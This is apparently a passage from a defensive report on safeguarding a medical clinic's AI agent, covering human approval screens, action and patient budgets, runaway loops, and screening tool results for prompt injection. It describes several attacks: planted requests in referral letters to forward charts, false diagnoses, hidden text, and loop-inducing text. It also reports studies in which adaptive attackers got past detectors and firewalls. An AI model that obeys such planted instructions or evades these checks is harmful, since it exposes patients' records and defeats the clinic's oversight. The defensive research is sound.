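Most of the improvement came from showing reviewers the evidence. Linking the evidence together may or may not have helped further, since the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. When a violation depended on several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 with each of the two fuller screens. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved about a quarter of bad requests, though they had strong reason to expect them in the study.

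For the clinic, these results favour a screen that points out where the claim differs from the rest of the record. If the letter in version B falsely states that the patient has heart failure, the clerk might see this:

```
HELD: file_claim, version 1
Patient, insurer and amount: match the clinic's records
Diagnosis: heart failure
  Source: referral letter, uploaded through the portal
  In the clinic's own notes: no
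  In earlier claims: no
  Heart failure drugs or test results on file: none
```

The gate's existing checks can fill in most of these lines. For the last line, a clinician would have to supply a list of the drugs and tests that usually go with each diagnosis. The screen shows the clerk what to ask the referring practice, but it doesn't prove that the diagnosis is false. Hossain and colleagues tested bad requests that broke a user's instruction. They didn't test cases like version B, in which the claim breaks no instruction.

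Approval prompts should also show whether the clinic can undo the action, a suggestion that *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) makes for software tools. A short delay before messages leave the clinic would let staff recall more of them.

Rare actions that could seriously injure someone, such as an order for a chemotherapy drug, may justify a second reviewer. But if each reviewer independently missed two thirds of errors, as the physicians in the simulation did, the pair would still miss 44%. The real figure would probably be higher, because two people looking at the same screen will often miss the same things. The second reviewer should work out the right order from the chart before seeing the agent's version.

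Automatic rules can handle much of the remaining review work. When Hossain and colleagues used their monitor as a gate with no person involved, one agent carried out harmful actions in 5.0% of attacked runs, down from 43.3%, and completed 100 of 120 ordinary tasks instead of 104. They suggest sending a case to a person when the monitor lacks the evidence for a decision.

A clinic can also adapt Anthropic's method to test its own reviewers. It could occasionally place false claims in the queue, marked so that the gate would never send them, and count how many the staff catch. This might also make the staff more attentive. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of health professionals who use AI for documentation, people who had come across errors reported checking more thoroughly.

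### Partial coverage in a real product

Amigo provides voice and text agents for healthcare organizations. According to Amigo's *Runtime Safety* documentation, a customer can set the approval policy for each connected system to `none`, `writes` or `all`. The default is `none`, so no call waits for a person's approval until someone changes the setting.

With approval switched on, the software holds each tool call until an authorized reviewer decides, and it fails closed. This applies only to tools that the agent calls directly in a text conversation, not to tools called from its "companion skills" or to voice conversations. A clinic could test its agent by text, see the hold work, and then put the agent on the phone, where the same kind of tool call would run without approval.

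Voice calls have other protections. On supported tools, the server limits which patient's or other record the agent may write to. Staff can also listen to a call and take it over. Amigo compares the agent's spoken replies with the customer's guardrails, but it only records possible violations and doesn't stop the call. A separate feature that holds changes to outside systems for review is in private preview. A buyer would need to ask about approval for each channel and each route to a tool, because a product could support human approval but not offer it on any phone call.

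## What should a budget count, and what damage does it prevent?

Rules and reviewers mostly check one action at a time, and both let some bad actions through. A budget limits the total across actions, so it can limit the damage from a fault that nobody has noticed yet. How much damage it prevents depends on what it counts. Budgets for agents usually count the cost of running the model, but the number of patients affected matters more to a clinic.

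### Computation and consequences

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a budget as limits on tokens, latency, money or energy, which all measure computation. A clinic also needs limits on consequences, such as how many different patients' charts the agent opens, how many messages it sends, how many claims it files and the total dollar amount of those claims.

A run can be cheap and still do a lot of harm. Suppose an agent has a search tool that returns 50 patient charts at a time. It could open a thousand charts in twenty calls, which a limit of 30 steps would allow. If the tool saves the charts to a file, the model reads almost none of the text, so the run costs very little.

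The cost of a run depends heavily on the length of the conversation, because the provider charges again for every earlier tool result with each new request. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give a formula for this. If the starting text has *P* tokens, each tool result adds *T* tokens, and the software calls the model *N* times, the total input is:

> *N* × *P* + *N*(*N* − 1)/2 × *T*

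If an agent starts with 2,000 tokens, each result adds 1,000, and every call resends all the earlier text, ten calls use 65,000 tokens and forty calls use 860,000. Four times as many calls cost about thirteen times as much, before any discount for repeated text. A careful review of one complicated chart can therefore cost far more than a short run that sends the wrong letter to 200 patients.

Limits on computation are still worth having because they stop runaway loops and cap the clinic's bill, but they are a poor guide to how many patients a fault could reach.

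### Reserving before the call

Many existing tools add up spending after each call, so they detect an overrun only once the money has gone. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, argues for reserving the money first. Applied to any kind of budget, the procedure is:

1. The action gate checks the call against its ordinary rules.
2. The counter reserves the most that the call could use, or refuses the call if too little remains.
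3. The software runs the call.
4. The counter replaces the reservation with the actual use and returns the rest.

Sometimes it is unclear whether a call worked. For example, an insurer's system might accept a claim and then time out before confirming it. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, frees the budget reserved for a call only when the call certainly never started. If the outcome is unclear and no better measurement exists, it counts the maximum against the budget. The clinic should likewise count the claim as filed until somebody checks, or the agent may file it again.

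Reserving budget in advance works better for consequences than for computation. Each message counts as one, and the clinic can limit the number of charts a search may return. The cost of a model call is harder to predict, and Khan's default method set aside four to six times what the calls actually cost. Costs are even harder to predict for reasoning models, because providers bill for hidden reasoning that the usual output limit may not cover. For those models, Khan recommends relying mainly on the provider's own controls.

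Retries and sub-agents (agents that the main agent starts to do part of a job) should share one budget. If each gets a new budget, the total has no limit. *Agent libOS* counts each action against the budget of the process that took it and of every process above it. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each subtask a single budget that retrying or replanning can't renew. Recovery after a fault has a separate budget, which the agent can't refill either.

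A shared account can still be overspent if two sub-agents check the balance at the same moment, see room for one more message, and each send one. When Khan ran sub-agents on an unlocked counter, they overspent in all 30 trials. With a lock, which lets only one sub-agent check and deduct at a time, they never overspent. Locks are a standard programming technique, but a developer has to remember to add one. Khan's own library, written in the programming language Rust, prevents code that uses the same allowance twice from compiling.

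The counter must be outside the model, because models are poor at counting their own tool calls. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) found that every model it tested failed to regulate its tool use when the prompt only implied the costs. Telling the agent how much of its budget remains can still help it plan. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) reports that agents used their calls more effectively when they were told their budget.

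### The token bucket

A token bucket is a common way to limit how fast something happens. The tokens here are permits, not the pieces of text that a model reads. The bucket holds at most *b* permits and gains *r* new ones an hour until it is full. Each action uses one permit, and an agent must wait if the bucket is empty.

The agent can start with no more than *b* permits, and in *T* hours it gains no more than *rT*. The number of actions in that time is therefore at most:

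> *b* + *rT*

Suppose the clinic gives its messaging tool a bucket with *b* = 10 and *r* = 20 an hour. A faulty agent can send ten messages at once and then one every three minutes. If staff notice within an hour, the agent will have sent at most 30 messages.

If nobody notices the fault, the agent can send 10 + 20 × 8 = 170 messages in an eight-hour shift and 490 in a full day. The clinic therefore also needs a fixed daily cap. A cap of 60 would stop the faulty agent after two and a half hours.

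A daily cap that resets at midnight would let the agent send 60 messages just before midnight and 60 just after. The bucket prevents this because it never holds more than ten permits, so the two limits work best together.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a token bucket shared by all the agents that use the same model provider account. A shared bucket also matters for limiting messages, since five agents with separate buckets could send five times as many messages as five agents sharing one.

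### A limit on the loss

The clinic's gate already limits the referral agent to one chart per task. A cap on the number of patients matters if that rule fails, or if an agent's job covers many patients, such as finding everyone who is due for a vaccine.

If such an agent goes wrong and opens 20 different patients' charts a minute, and staff notice after an hour, it will have exposed 1,200 patients. A cap of 40 distinct patients a day would stop it after two minutes, with 40 exposed. The number of patients exposed could also affect what an American clinic has to report after a breach.

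The budget should count distinct patients, so that rereading one chart five times uses only one unit of the budget. A budget that counted every chart opening would interrupt an agent that was carefully checking a single record.

The daily cap limits the loss within a day no matter how quickly anyone notices, but over longer periods the loss still depends on how soon someone does. An attacker who opens 40 charts a day for 30 days can reach the same 1,200 patients, so the clinic also needs a monthly cap or someone to investigate repeated days at the limit.

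A budget should limit the total dollar value of claims as well as their number. Twenty-five claims of $400 total $10,000, but 25 claims for surgery could total far more.

These figures come from arithmetic, not experiments. The tests described below limited computation, not the number of patients or messages. A clinic would have to set its caps from its own logs, perhaps by taking its busiest normal day and adding a margin.

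A cap also doesn't prevent some harm. The 40 patients have still lost their privacy. In version A of the referral letter, one message is enough to send the chart to a stranger, and in version B one claim puts a false diagnosis in the insurer's files. *Agent libOS* points out that a budget limits how much permitted work may run but doesn't authorize any of it. The gate therefore still has to check each call.

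An attacker can also learn where the limit is. Zhang and colleagues tested an attack in which a malicious tool returned small results at first, then slightly more each time the agent called it again, since another call suggested that no limit had been reached. Their defence combines limits on the size of the conversation, its growth, the number of calls and the total cost. It stopped all seven attack sequences they wrote with full knowledge of the settings, and none spent more than $0.105 against a $0.10 cap. The attacker could still use almost everything below the cap.

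### Runaway loops

Agents can also exhaust a budget without any attacker. Khan searched the public issue trackers of 21 software projects and collected 63 confirmed reports of agents overrunning their budgets. The largest single loss was about $2,150. Retry loops were the largest group in the wider catalogue, with 27 of 110 entries, but two reviewers agreed only moderately on how to sort the causes. Because Khan deliberately searched for these problems, the catalogue shows that they recur but not how common they are.

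Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 loops without an effective limit, in 47 projects (fewer than 1%). The scanner missed some loops, and a check of other tools' results turned up seven more. The most common causes were retries and repeated tool calls with no cap. In one NVIDIA example of a virtual assistant, when the model returns an empty answer, the software asks for a real one and tries again, with no limit on the number of attempts. Hou and colleagues identified these loops from the code, so the count doesn't measure how often each one runs without stopping in practice.

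A limit may not cover every loop. Suppose the clinic allows its claims agent ten turns per run, and a checking program restarts the agent whenever it rejects the result. Nothing limits the number of runs, even though each one stays within ten turns. If every run sends the patient an update, the patient keeps getting messages for as long as the agent is restarted. A cap of three messages for the whole task would stop the messages after the third, wherever the loop was.

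Attackers can cause loops on purpose. *LoopTrap* (2026) plants text meant to persuade an agent that its task isn't finished. Agents easily ignored generic text, but text tailored to the task, which named the right people or places and suggested plausible further checks, kept them working for two to four times as many steps. *Agents of Chaos* cites earlier work in which injections caused endless loops more than 80% of the time.

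One such attack usually costs little. Zhang and colleagues ran 243 sessions on six families of models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. In the most extreme session, the model processed 14,293 times as much input as in its first call, partly because the sessions began with a request of only two to ten tokens. Among the sessions with a known price, the most expensive attack cost $3.40, compared with $0.025 for the most expensive ordinary session. At $3.40 each, a thousand uploaded letters would cost a clinic $3,400, and the agent might do no useful work in the meantime.

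### Do shorter runs prevent injection?

In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) tested whether a tight limit on turns would also protect an agent from planted instructions. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and each of the 20 office tasks normally took three tool calls. Rashidi put a malicious instruction in one of the first five tool results and counted how often the agent carried it out.

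| Tool result with the instruction | Trials | Agent got far enough to read it | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 18 | 12 (60%) |
| Second | 20 | 7 | 4 (20%) |
| Third | 20 | 7 | 2 (10%) |
| Fourth | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| Fifth | 20 | 1 | 0 |

Most of the fall from 60% to zero happened because the agent usually finished before it reached the later results, so the fall doesn't show that later instructions are harmless. Among the agents that did read the instruction, a smaller share obeyed it when it appeared later in the task, but the numbers are too small to be sure. The clinic's agent opens the chart first, so the referral letter arrives in the first tool result, where attacks succeeded most often.

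Changing the turn limit had no meaningful effect on how often attacks succeeded. With limits of three, five and seven turns, attacks through the first result succeeded in 60%, 60% and 65% of trials. For the second and third results, the success rate did not change with the limit. (A summary chart gives 10% for the three-turn limit, but the results table and text give 60%.) A successful attack could take as few as two steps, one to read the instruction and one to send the data, so any limit that lets the agent do its job also allows the attack.

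The tasks seldom needed more than three calls, so even the lowest limit rarely interrupted anything. The study therefore doesn't show how a limit would affect a longer attack, such as one that opens hundreds of charts. Claude Haiku 4.5, the other model Rashidi tested, never carried out the instruction. But in nine of the 20 trials with the instruction in the first result, it called no tools, which would make it a poor agent for the clinic.

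### The cost of stopping

Budgets also stop legitimate work. Zhang and colleagues tested a limit of five tool-using turns in a row on 60 workflows that needed 8 to 12 steps, and the limit interrupted all of them. The same settings allowed 15 tool calls in total, but the medical tasks in PhysicianBench took 27 on average. A hospital that copied those settings would stop most of its agents partway through such tasks.

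They also compared two spending limits on 24 tasks with a single model, Mistral Small 4. The agent completed 13 tasks under a fixed cap of $0.10. It completed 22 under a cap that rose to $0.13 and then $0.16 when the software confirmed that the agent had reached a milestone. The agent's own claims of progress didn't raise the cap. The average cost rose only from $0.099 to $0.113.

It isn't clear how much of that improvement came from checking progress, because the second version could also spend up to 60% more. A flat cap of $0.16 might have done as well on these benign tasks. Checking progress should matter more under attack, since an agent stuck in a loop reaches no milestones and gets no more money. A clinic could use this method for model costs, but it shouldn't give an agent access to more charts just because the agent has finished some work.

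Where the agent stops matters too. If it files a claim and reaches its limit before attaching the referral letter, the insurer may reject the claim. If it cancels an appointment and can't book the new one, the patient may wait weeks longer for care. The clinic can avoid most of these problems by treating linked actions as a group. Before the agent starts a group, the counter reserves enough of the budget to finish it. If too little remains, the agent doesn't start and the task goes to staff.

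Attackers can also exploit a limit. Zhang and colleagues point out that an attack that wastes money also disrupts the service once a budget cuts the agent off. Suppose the clinic allows 60 messages a day and three per task. Someone could use up the day's allowance by uploading 20 letters that each get the agent to send three pointless messages to contacts on file. The agent then couldn't send patients their real messages.

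The clinic can limit this by giving tasks that start with a portal upload a separate, smaller allowance, and by reserving part of the daily total for urgent work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends priority queues, in which urgent requests go ahead of routine ones. Calls that the gate blocks shouldn't count toward the allowance, or an attacker could exhaust it with messages that never go out. A separate count of blocked calls would still be a useful alarm.

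### Budgets for the clinic

The table gives example limits for the clinic. The numbers are illustrative, and a real clinic would set them from its own workload.

| What the counter tracks | Limit per task | Limit per day | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct patients opened | 1 | 40 | The software refuses further charts at once and alerts a named person |
| Messages sent | 3 | 60, through a bucket with *b* = 10 and *r* = 20 an hour | The agent finishes any group it has started, and staff send the rest |
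| Claims filed | 1 | 25 | The same, with the remaining claims going to billing staff |
| Dollars claimed | The clinic's charge for the visit | $10,000 | Billing staff review any further claims |
| Cost of running the model | $2 | $100 | The agent uses a small reserve to finish its current group, then stops |

The rule for patients is the strictest because nobody can undo a stranger seeing a chart, whereas staff can usually repair a half-finished filing. If staff suspect an attack, they should stop everything immediately and use the log to find what the agent left unfinished.

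The software might alert staff at 80% of a daily cap, which is 32 patients or 48 messages, so that they have time to act before the limit is reached. Reaching 32 patients by late afternoon may be normal, but reaching 32 by 9:05 a.m. suggests a fault, which an alert on the hourly rate would catch sooner.

Sometimes the clinic will need to exceed a limit, for example when a drug recall means contacting 200 patients in one afternoon. A named manager could then grant a fixed number of extra messages that expire at the end of the day, with the reason logged. The override should raise only the message limit, so the gate still checks every patient and recipient. Zhang and colleagues suggest a hierarchy in which people with less authority can tighten a limit but not loosen it. The agent may report that it has run out of messages, but it should not be able to grant itself more.

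If staff approve the same override every Friday, the cap is too low, and they will probably stop reading the requests. Urgent care shouldn't depend on an override. The limits apply to the agent, so a nurse should always be able to open the chart and call the patient directly.

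## How are tool results screened, and how often does screening fail?

Screening checks each tool result before the model reads it, whereas a budget limits what an agent can do once it has been misled. Screening stops many crude attacks, but it also flags some harmless text, and attackers who can test their wording against a detector usually get past it.

### Who wrote the chart?

The clinic knows that a `read_chart` result came from its own EHR, but not who wrote every sentence in it. A chart can include patients' portal messages, letters from other practices, insurers' explanations of refused claims, and faxes scanned by front-desk staff. The EHR files all of these under the patient's name and returns them through the same tool.

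Copying makes the origin of text even harder to trace. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) point out in *The Model Knows Better* that progress notes contain text copied from earlier notes and other systems. If a doctor pastes a paragraph of the referral letter into a visit note, any planted text in it appears under the name of someone the clinic trusts. An agent that writes summaries to the chart can spread planted text in the same way. The clinic therefore has good reason to screen text each time the agent reads it, even if the clinic already screens documents on arrival.

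### The steps in order

The clinic's software could handle each result in six steps, starting with the ones that ordinary code can do reliably:

1. Check the structure. FHIR data has a fixed format, so code can reject a birth date that isn't a date or a diagnosis code that doesn't exist. This keeps planted sentences out of those fields, but not out of notes, letters and other free text.
2. Pass on only the fields the task needs. To file a claim, the agent needs the letter, the diagnoses and the insurance details, but probably not ten years of portal messages.
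3. Remove content that a person wouldn't see. Shaw gives the example of an instruction inside an HTML comment, which a human reader never sees but a model reads like any other text. White text on a white page works the same way. For a PDF, the software can turn each page into an image and read the text back from that.
4. Label the source. The software records that the letter came through the portal and keeps the label where the action gate can use it. It may also put markers around the letter for the model to read.
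5. Run a detector, a program that estimates whether the remaining text contains an injection.
6. If the detector flags the result, block it, clean it, quarantine it or reduce the agent's permissions.

Removing markup and labelling the source can also make a detector more accurate. In *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026), removing formatting such as tables and links from the introductory pages of software projects cut the PIGuard detector's false alarms from 24.6% of harmless passages to 5.6%. Another detector, Sheltron, accepts a tag for the type of text. Tagging harmless customer-service records as tool results, instead of "other", cut its false alarms from 85.6% to 4.4%.

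Markers do less to protect the agent's own model. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested a defence that puts special characters around tool results. The defence reduced the attack success rate from 57.7% to 41.7% on AgentDojo, the benchmark of office and banking tasks, but only from 56.1% to 52.6% in simulated customer service.

The four possible responses to an alarm have different costs when the alarm is false:

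| Response | What happens to the letter | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Block | The agent receives an error message instead | The referral stops until staff take over |
| Clean | Software deletes the suspicious sentences and passes on the rest | The agent may miss a real medical instruction |
| Quarantine | A person reads the letter before the agent does | Staff time and a delay |
| Reduce permissions | The agent reads the letter but can't send messages or file claims for the rest of the task | Staff send the message or file the claim themselves |

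For most alarms, reducing the agent's permissions is probably the best choice for the clinic. The agent can still read the letter and draft the claim, so a false alarm wastes only a few minutes. The letter can still distort the draft, though, so whoever finishes the task needs to know that the detector flagged the letter.

### How accurate are the detectors?

A detector's false-positive rate is the share of harmless results it flags. Most detectors produce a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold the clinic chooses. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed attacks. A fair comparison therefore sets every detector to the same false-positive rate, often 1%, and counts how many attacks each one catches.

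The simplest detectors search for patterns, such as phrases that often appear in attacks. They are fast and predictable, but they catch some kinds of attack better than others. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes an extended pattern detector that caught every planted attempt to steal data in a small set of generated business documents, but only half of the attempts to override instructions. One extension also raised the detector's false alarms from 3 to 13 on NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks.

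Liu compared fifteen small classifiers, which are models trained to tell attacks from harmless text, and two general-purpose language models acting as judges. To get tool results that were certainly harmless, he replayed the correct tool calls for each task in the agent benchmarks AgentDojo and τ-bench, with no attack present. τ-bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. He then added published attacks and counted how many each detector caught. He also used BIPIA, an older collection of emails, tables and code with planted instructions.

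The table shows some of the results. It gives false alarms at each detector's default threshold and attacks caught at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Detector | False alarms, AgentDojo | False alarms, τ-bench | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
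| Prismor | 6.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Meta's Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as a judge | Not given | 4.4% | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as a judge | Not given | 5.4% | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

PIGuard scored highest on BIPIA but near the bottom on AgentDojo. Liu found 1,116 BIPIA examples in PIGuard's published training data, so its high score shows mainly that it recognizes the kind of text it trained on. Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks. Liu found no overlap between those benchmarks and the parts of Horizon-Labs's training data he checked, but that data included instructions planted in tool results. A clinic should therefore give little weight to a vendor's benchmark score and test the detector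 on the clinic's own tool results.

False alarm rates were more consistent across the two agent benchmarks, but a detector's rate on ordinary prose didn't predict its rate on tool results. ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2% of business emails and 30.1% of AgentDojo's tool results. PIGuard gave its maximum score to a tool result that contained only the message "Password updated."

One false alarm can stop a task. The detector PIGuard flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless tool results, which would have blocked 59.8% of the tasks. Medical tasks may be blocked more often because they can involve many tool calls. PhysicianBench tasks took 27 calls on average, so a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would raise at least one false alarm in about 24% of tasks, if the alarms were independent.

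Horizon-Labs flagged none of AgentDojo's 339 harmless results, but a detector that wrongly flags nearly 1% of harmless results could also flag none by chance. All the data came from simulations, and none of it was medical.

A second language model can consider the user's request as well as the tool result. Liu's two judges still did no better than the best classifiers, though the judges were small, older models and he tried only one prompt. The prompt asked whether the text tried to make the assistant do something the user hadn't requested. With that prompt, the Qwen judge caught only 1% of the BIPIA attacks that changed how the assistant answered the user's own question. A second model can also be too strict. When Shaw used one to check proposed tool calls instead of results, 11.5% of harmless tasks failed, and security didn't improve.

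Some detectors, called probes, are small classifiers that read the numbers the agent's own model computes internally as it processes text. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found that standard tests of probes are too easy, because a classifier could score well from the length of the text and its position in the conversation, without using the model.

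In tests on six open models, probes gave fewer false alarms after retraining on pairs of conversations that were alike except for the injection. The false alarm rate fell from 41–80% to 4–27% on conversations without an injection, and from 92–98% to 3–16% on harmless text formatted like an attack. With a threshold set on normal traffic, the retrained probes detected a median of 95% of the attacks that had succeeded against the agent. In applications that were new to the probes, false alarms stayed low but detection rates varied. A clinic can use a probe only if it or its vendor can read the model's internal values. Companies that sell access to closed models generally don't provide these values.

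### Firewalls around the tools

Bhagwatkar and colleagues put two filters, called firewalls, between an agent and its tools. Both are language models that see the user's original request. The tool-input firewall strips a proposed call of private data the tool doesn't need, much like an action gate that amends calls. The tool-output firewall rewrites each result to leave out anything that looks like an injected instruction. The table shows how the firewalls performed on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as the agent.

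| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 57.7% |
| A standard injection detector | 41.5% | 8.0% |
| Tool-input firewall | 70.0% | 18.2% |
| Tool-output firewall | 74.1% | 0% |
| Both firewalls | 58.4% | 0% |

The tool-output firewall stopped every attack and interfered less with ordinary tasks than the detector did. Adding the tool-input firewall gave no further protection in this test and removed data that some tasks needed. On τ-bench, the detector also stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 6.9% of its ordinary tasks, down from 51.7%. With the tool-output firewall, it completed 59.1%.

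Bhagwatkar and colleagues conclude from these perfect scores that the benchmarks are too easy, and they found faults in three of them:

- Agent Security Bench gave the agent the attacker's tools even when the agent hadn't chosen them, then counted their use as a successful attack. When the agent could choose its own tools, the success rate fell from about 70% to 9.25%.
- In some AgentDojo tasks, the planted text replaced information that the agent needed, such as the amounts on a bill, so no agent could have finished. Fixing this and some overly strict scoring raised the share of tasks completed under attack from 60.9% to 72.2%.
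- InjecAgent doesn't measure whether the agent can still do its job, so a defence that blocked everything would get a perfect score.

They also thought the attacks were too weak, because many used fixed phrases or tags that were easy to spot. On AgentDojo's office-chat tasks, they tried a standard attack first, then more deceptive ones, and finally an automated attacker that had information about the defence and revised its text. The tool-output firewall's failure rate rose from zero to 30%. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and delete injected text, failed in 75.5% of cases.

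Because the firewall rewrites every result, it might also change a dose or leave out an allergy in a patient's chart. Bhagwatkar and colleagues report no false positives, but they reviewed nine tasks that went worse with the firewall and found that it had removed text the agent needed in two of them. A clinic would do better to have the language model mark suspicious sentences and let ordinary code delete them, which leaves every other word unchanged.

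### Clinical notes are full of commands

A detector that looks for instructions will find many in an ordinary chart. Doctors write "stop metformin before the scan", "disregard Tuesday's potassium result, the sample was damaged" and "please send your findings to our office". If screening deletes the first instruction, the agent may tell the patient to keep taking the drug, and if it deletes the second, the agent may act on a false result.

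Studies outside medicine suggest that screening will cause false alarms. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports a 5.7% false-positive rate for a set of combined defences. Most of the false positives were legitimate text that resembled instructions, such as technical documentation. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) warns that a detector can do well in tests on attacks and ordinary text but still block harmless messages that contain trigger words.

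As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of an injection detector on real clinical notes. Sakib and colleagues came closer by testing two detectors, Prompt Guard 2 and DataSentinel, on 591 cases from medical licensing exams. Any case a detector flagged got no answer, yet neither detector lowered accuracy on the cases without an attack, so both must have flagged few or none of those cases. But exam cases mostly describe a patient and ask a question, and they probably contain fewer orders to staff than a real chart.

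In *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes*, filters of a different kind, a language model's safety filters for violence and self-harm, blocked 3 of 1,020 real hospital admission notes (0.3%). Few notes were blocked, but they may well describe patients in danger, and an agent should not miss their records.

A clinic could measure its own false-alarm rate before putting a detector into use by running it silently on a few months of past tool results, nearly all of them harmless, and counting the alarms. Referral letters, discharge instructions and medication changes need separate counts, because a low overall rate could hide a high rate for the documents that contain the most commands.

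### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a hospital's agents read 20,000 tool results a day, and two of them are malicious. Suppose also that the detector catches 90% of attacks and has a false-positive rate of 0.5%, which is better than many of the detectors Liu tested.

> True alarms: 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 a day
>
> False alarms: 19,998 × 0.005 ≈ 100 a day
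>
> Share of alarms that are real: 1.8 ÷ 101.8 ≈ 1.8%

Checking these alarms would take about five hours a day at three minutes each, and a reviewer would see more than fifty false alarms for every real one. The studies of approval found that people who review mostly harmless requests tend to start approving everything. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, or one harmless result in 10,000, for about half of the alarms to be real.

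Overall accuracy doesn't help in choosing a detector in these conditions, because a program that never raised an alarm would be right about 99.99% of the hospital's results. The same problem arose in the study of email agents, which used data from a public contest to attack an email assistant. Only 0.814% of the entries in one phase and 0.337% in the other fully succeeded, so a detector could score above 99% by predicting that every attack would fail.

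Adding a second detector can increase false alarms. *WAInjectBench* (2025), a test of detectors for web agents, found that combining detectors produced a false-positive rate nearly equal to the sum of their individual rates, because different detectors flagged different harmless texts. Raising an alarm only when two detectors agree should therefore remove most false alarms, but the pair would miss any attack that either one missed.

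Running the detector only where attacks are likely helps more. Suppose 1,000 of the hospital's 20,000 daily results contain text from outside, including the two malicious ones. Screening only those 1,000 would produce about five false alarms a day, and about a quarter of all alarms would be real. The hospital would have to count patient messages and scanned faxes as outside text, and would still miss planted text that a doctor had copied into a note.

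### Repeated and adaptive attacks

A detector that catches 90% of attacks gives a persistent attacker good odds. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is:

> 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

The attack succeeds only if it gets past the detector, the model follows the instruction, and the gate allows the call. The ten attempts would set off about nine alarms. If they all come from one portal account, the clinic can suspend that account after the second or third alarm, but an attacker with ten accounts would be harder to notice.

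Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker can learn from each failure. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one, using automated methods that repeatedly revised an attack and a contest with more than 500 human participants. The original evaluations reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but against adaptive attackers the rate rose above 90% for most of them.

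Four of the defences were detectors. Automated attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against ProtectAI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Many of the successful attacks contained nothing obviously harmful, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also have flagged a lot of harmless text.

The automated attacker in these tests saw the detector's score after each attempt and had plenty of computing power. Someone uploading a letter to a clinic would normally see neither the score nor the agent's actions. To keep it that way, the clinic should give every sender the same acknowledgement, whether or not the detector flagged the letter. An attacker could still practise on their own copy of any detector that is free to download, as most of those in Liu's comparison are. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for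 stopping unsophisticated attacks, as part of a wider defence.

Since then, AI developers have reported low attack success rates per attempt, but none has reported that a model is immune. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped write up the 2026 competition, in which some attacks succeeded against all 13 models. Dziemian and colleagues also found attack strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models. The organizers gave each developer the successful attacks on its own models and plan to repeat the competition every quarter. The competition tested the models' own resistance, so it doesn't show how much a separate detector would have helped.

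### Screening the two letters

In version A, the structure check passes the letter because it is free text that the agent needs for its task. If the attacker hid the request for the chart in a comment or in white text, the software removes the request and the attack fails.

If the request is in plain view, it reaches the detector. A good detector would probably flag a blunt command addressed to an AI system, but it might well miss a polite request to forward records to a practice's new office, because honest practices send the same request. If the detector does flag the letter, the software disables `send_message` for the rest of the task and alerts staff. If it doesn't, the clinic depends on the gate's rule about recipients.

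Version B falsely says that the patient has heart failure. It contains nothing for an injection detector to find, and only the source label shows that the diagnosis came from outside.

Sakib and colleagues tested similar attacks. Each attack inserted a passage arguing for a wrong answer into an exam case. Two of the eight types gave the model an instruction, and the other six tried to persuade it, for example by citing an invented study. With a single Llama model, the attacks turned a correct answer into the attacker's choice 52.2% of the time. Prompt Guard 2 reduced this to 27.5%, and PromptArmor to 17.7%. PromptArmor flagged none of the planted texts in two other medical test sets, where the attacks used persuasion without instructions.

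The same models could often recognize the false text when asked about it separately. Sakib and colleagues took the cases in which a model had followed the planted passage and asked it to check that passage against the patient's symptoms and test results. It rejected the passage in 84% to 89% of them. They built a defence on this finding:

1. A small model labels each sentence in the record as either a finding, such as a symptom or test result, or a judgment, such as a diagnosis or recommendation.
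2. After the system gives its answer, a second model checks whether any of the judgments support that answer. If none do, the answer stands.
3. Otherwise, the second model compares each judgment with the findings alone.
4. The software deletes the judgments that the findings don't support, and the system answers again.

With this defence, attacks on the single Llama model succeeded 5.6% of the time. On records with no planted text, the defence changed 0.2% of correct answers. It was weaker against an attacker who rewrote the planted text up to five times after seeing the system's answers. These attacks succeeded 27% to 35% of the time, compared with 54% to 84% without the defence.

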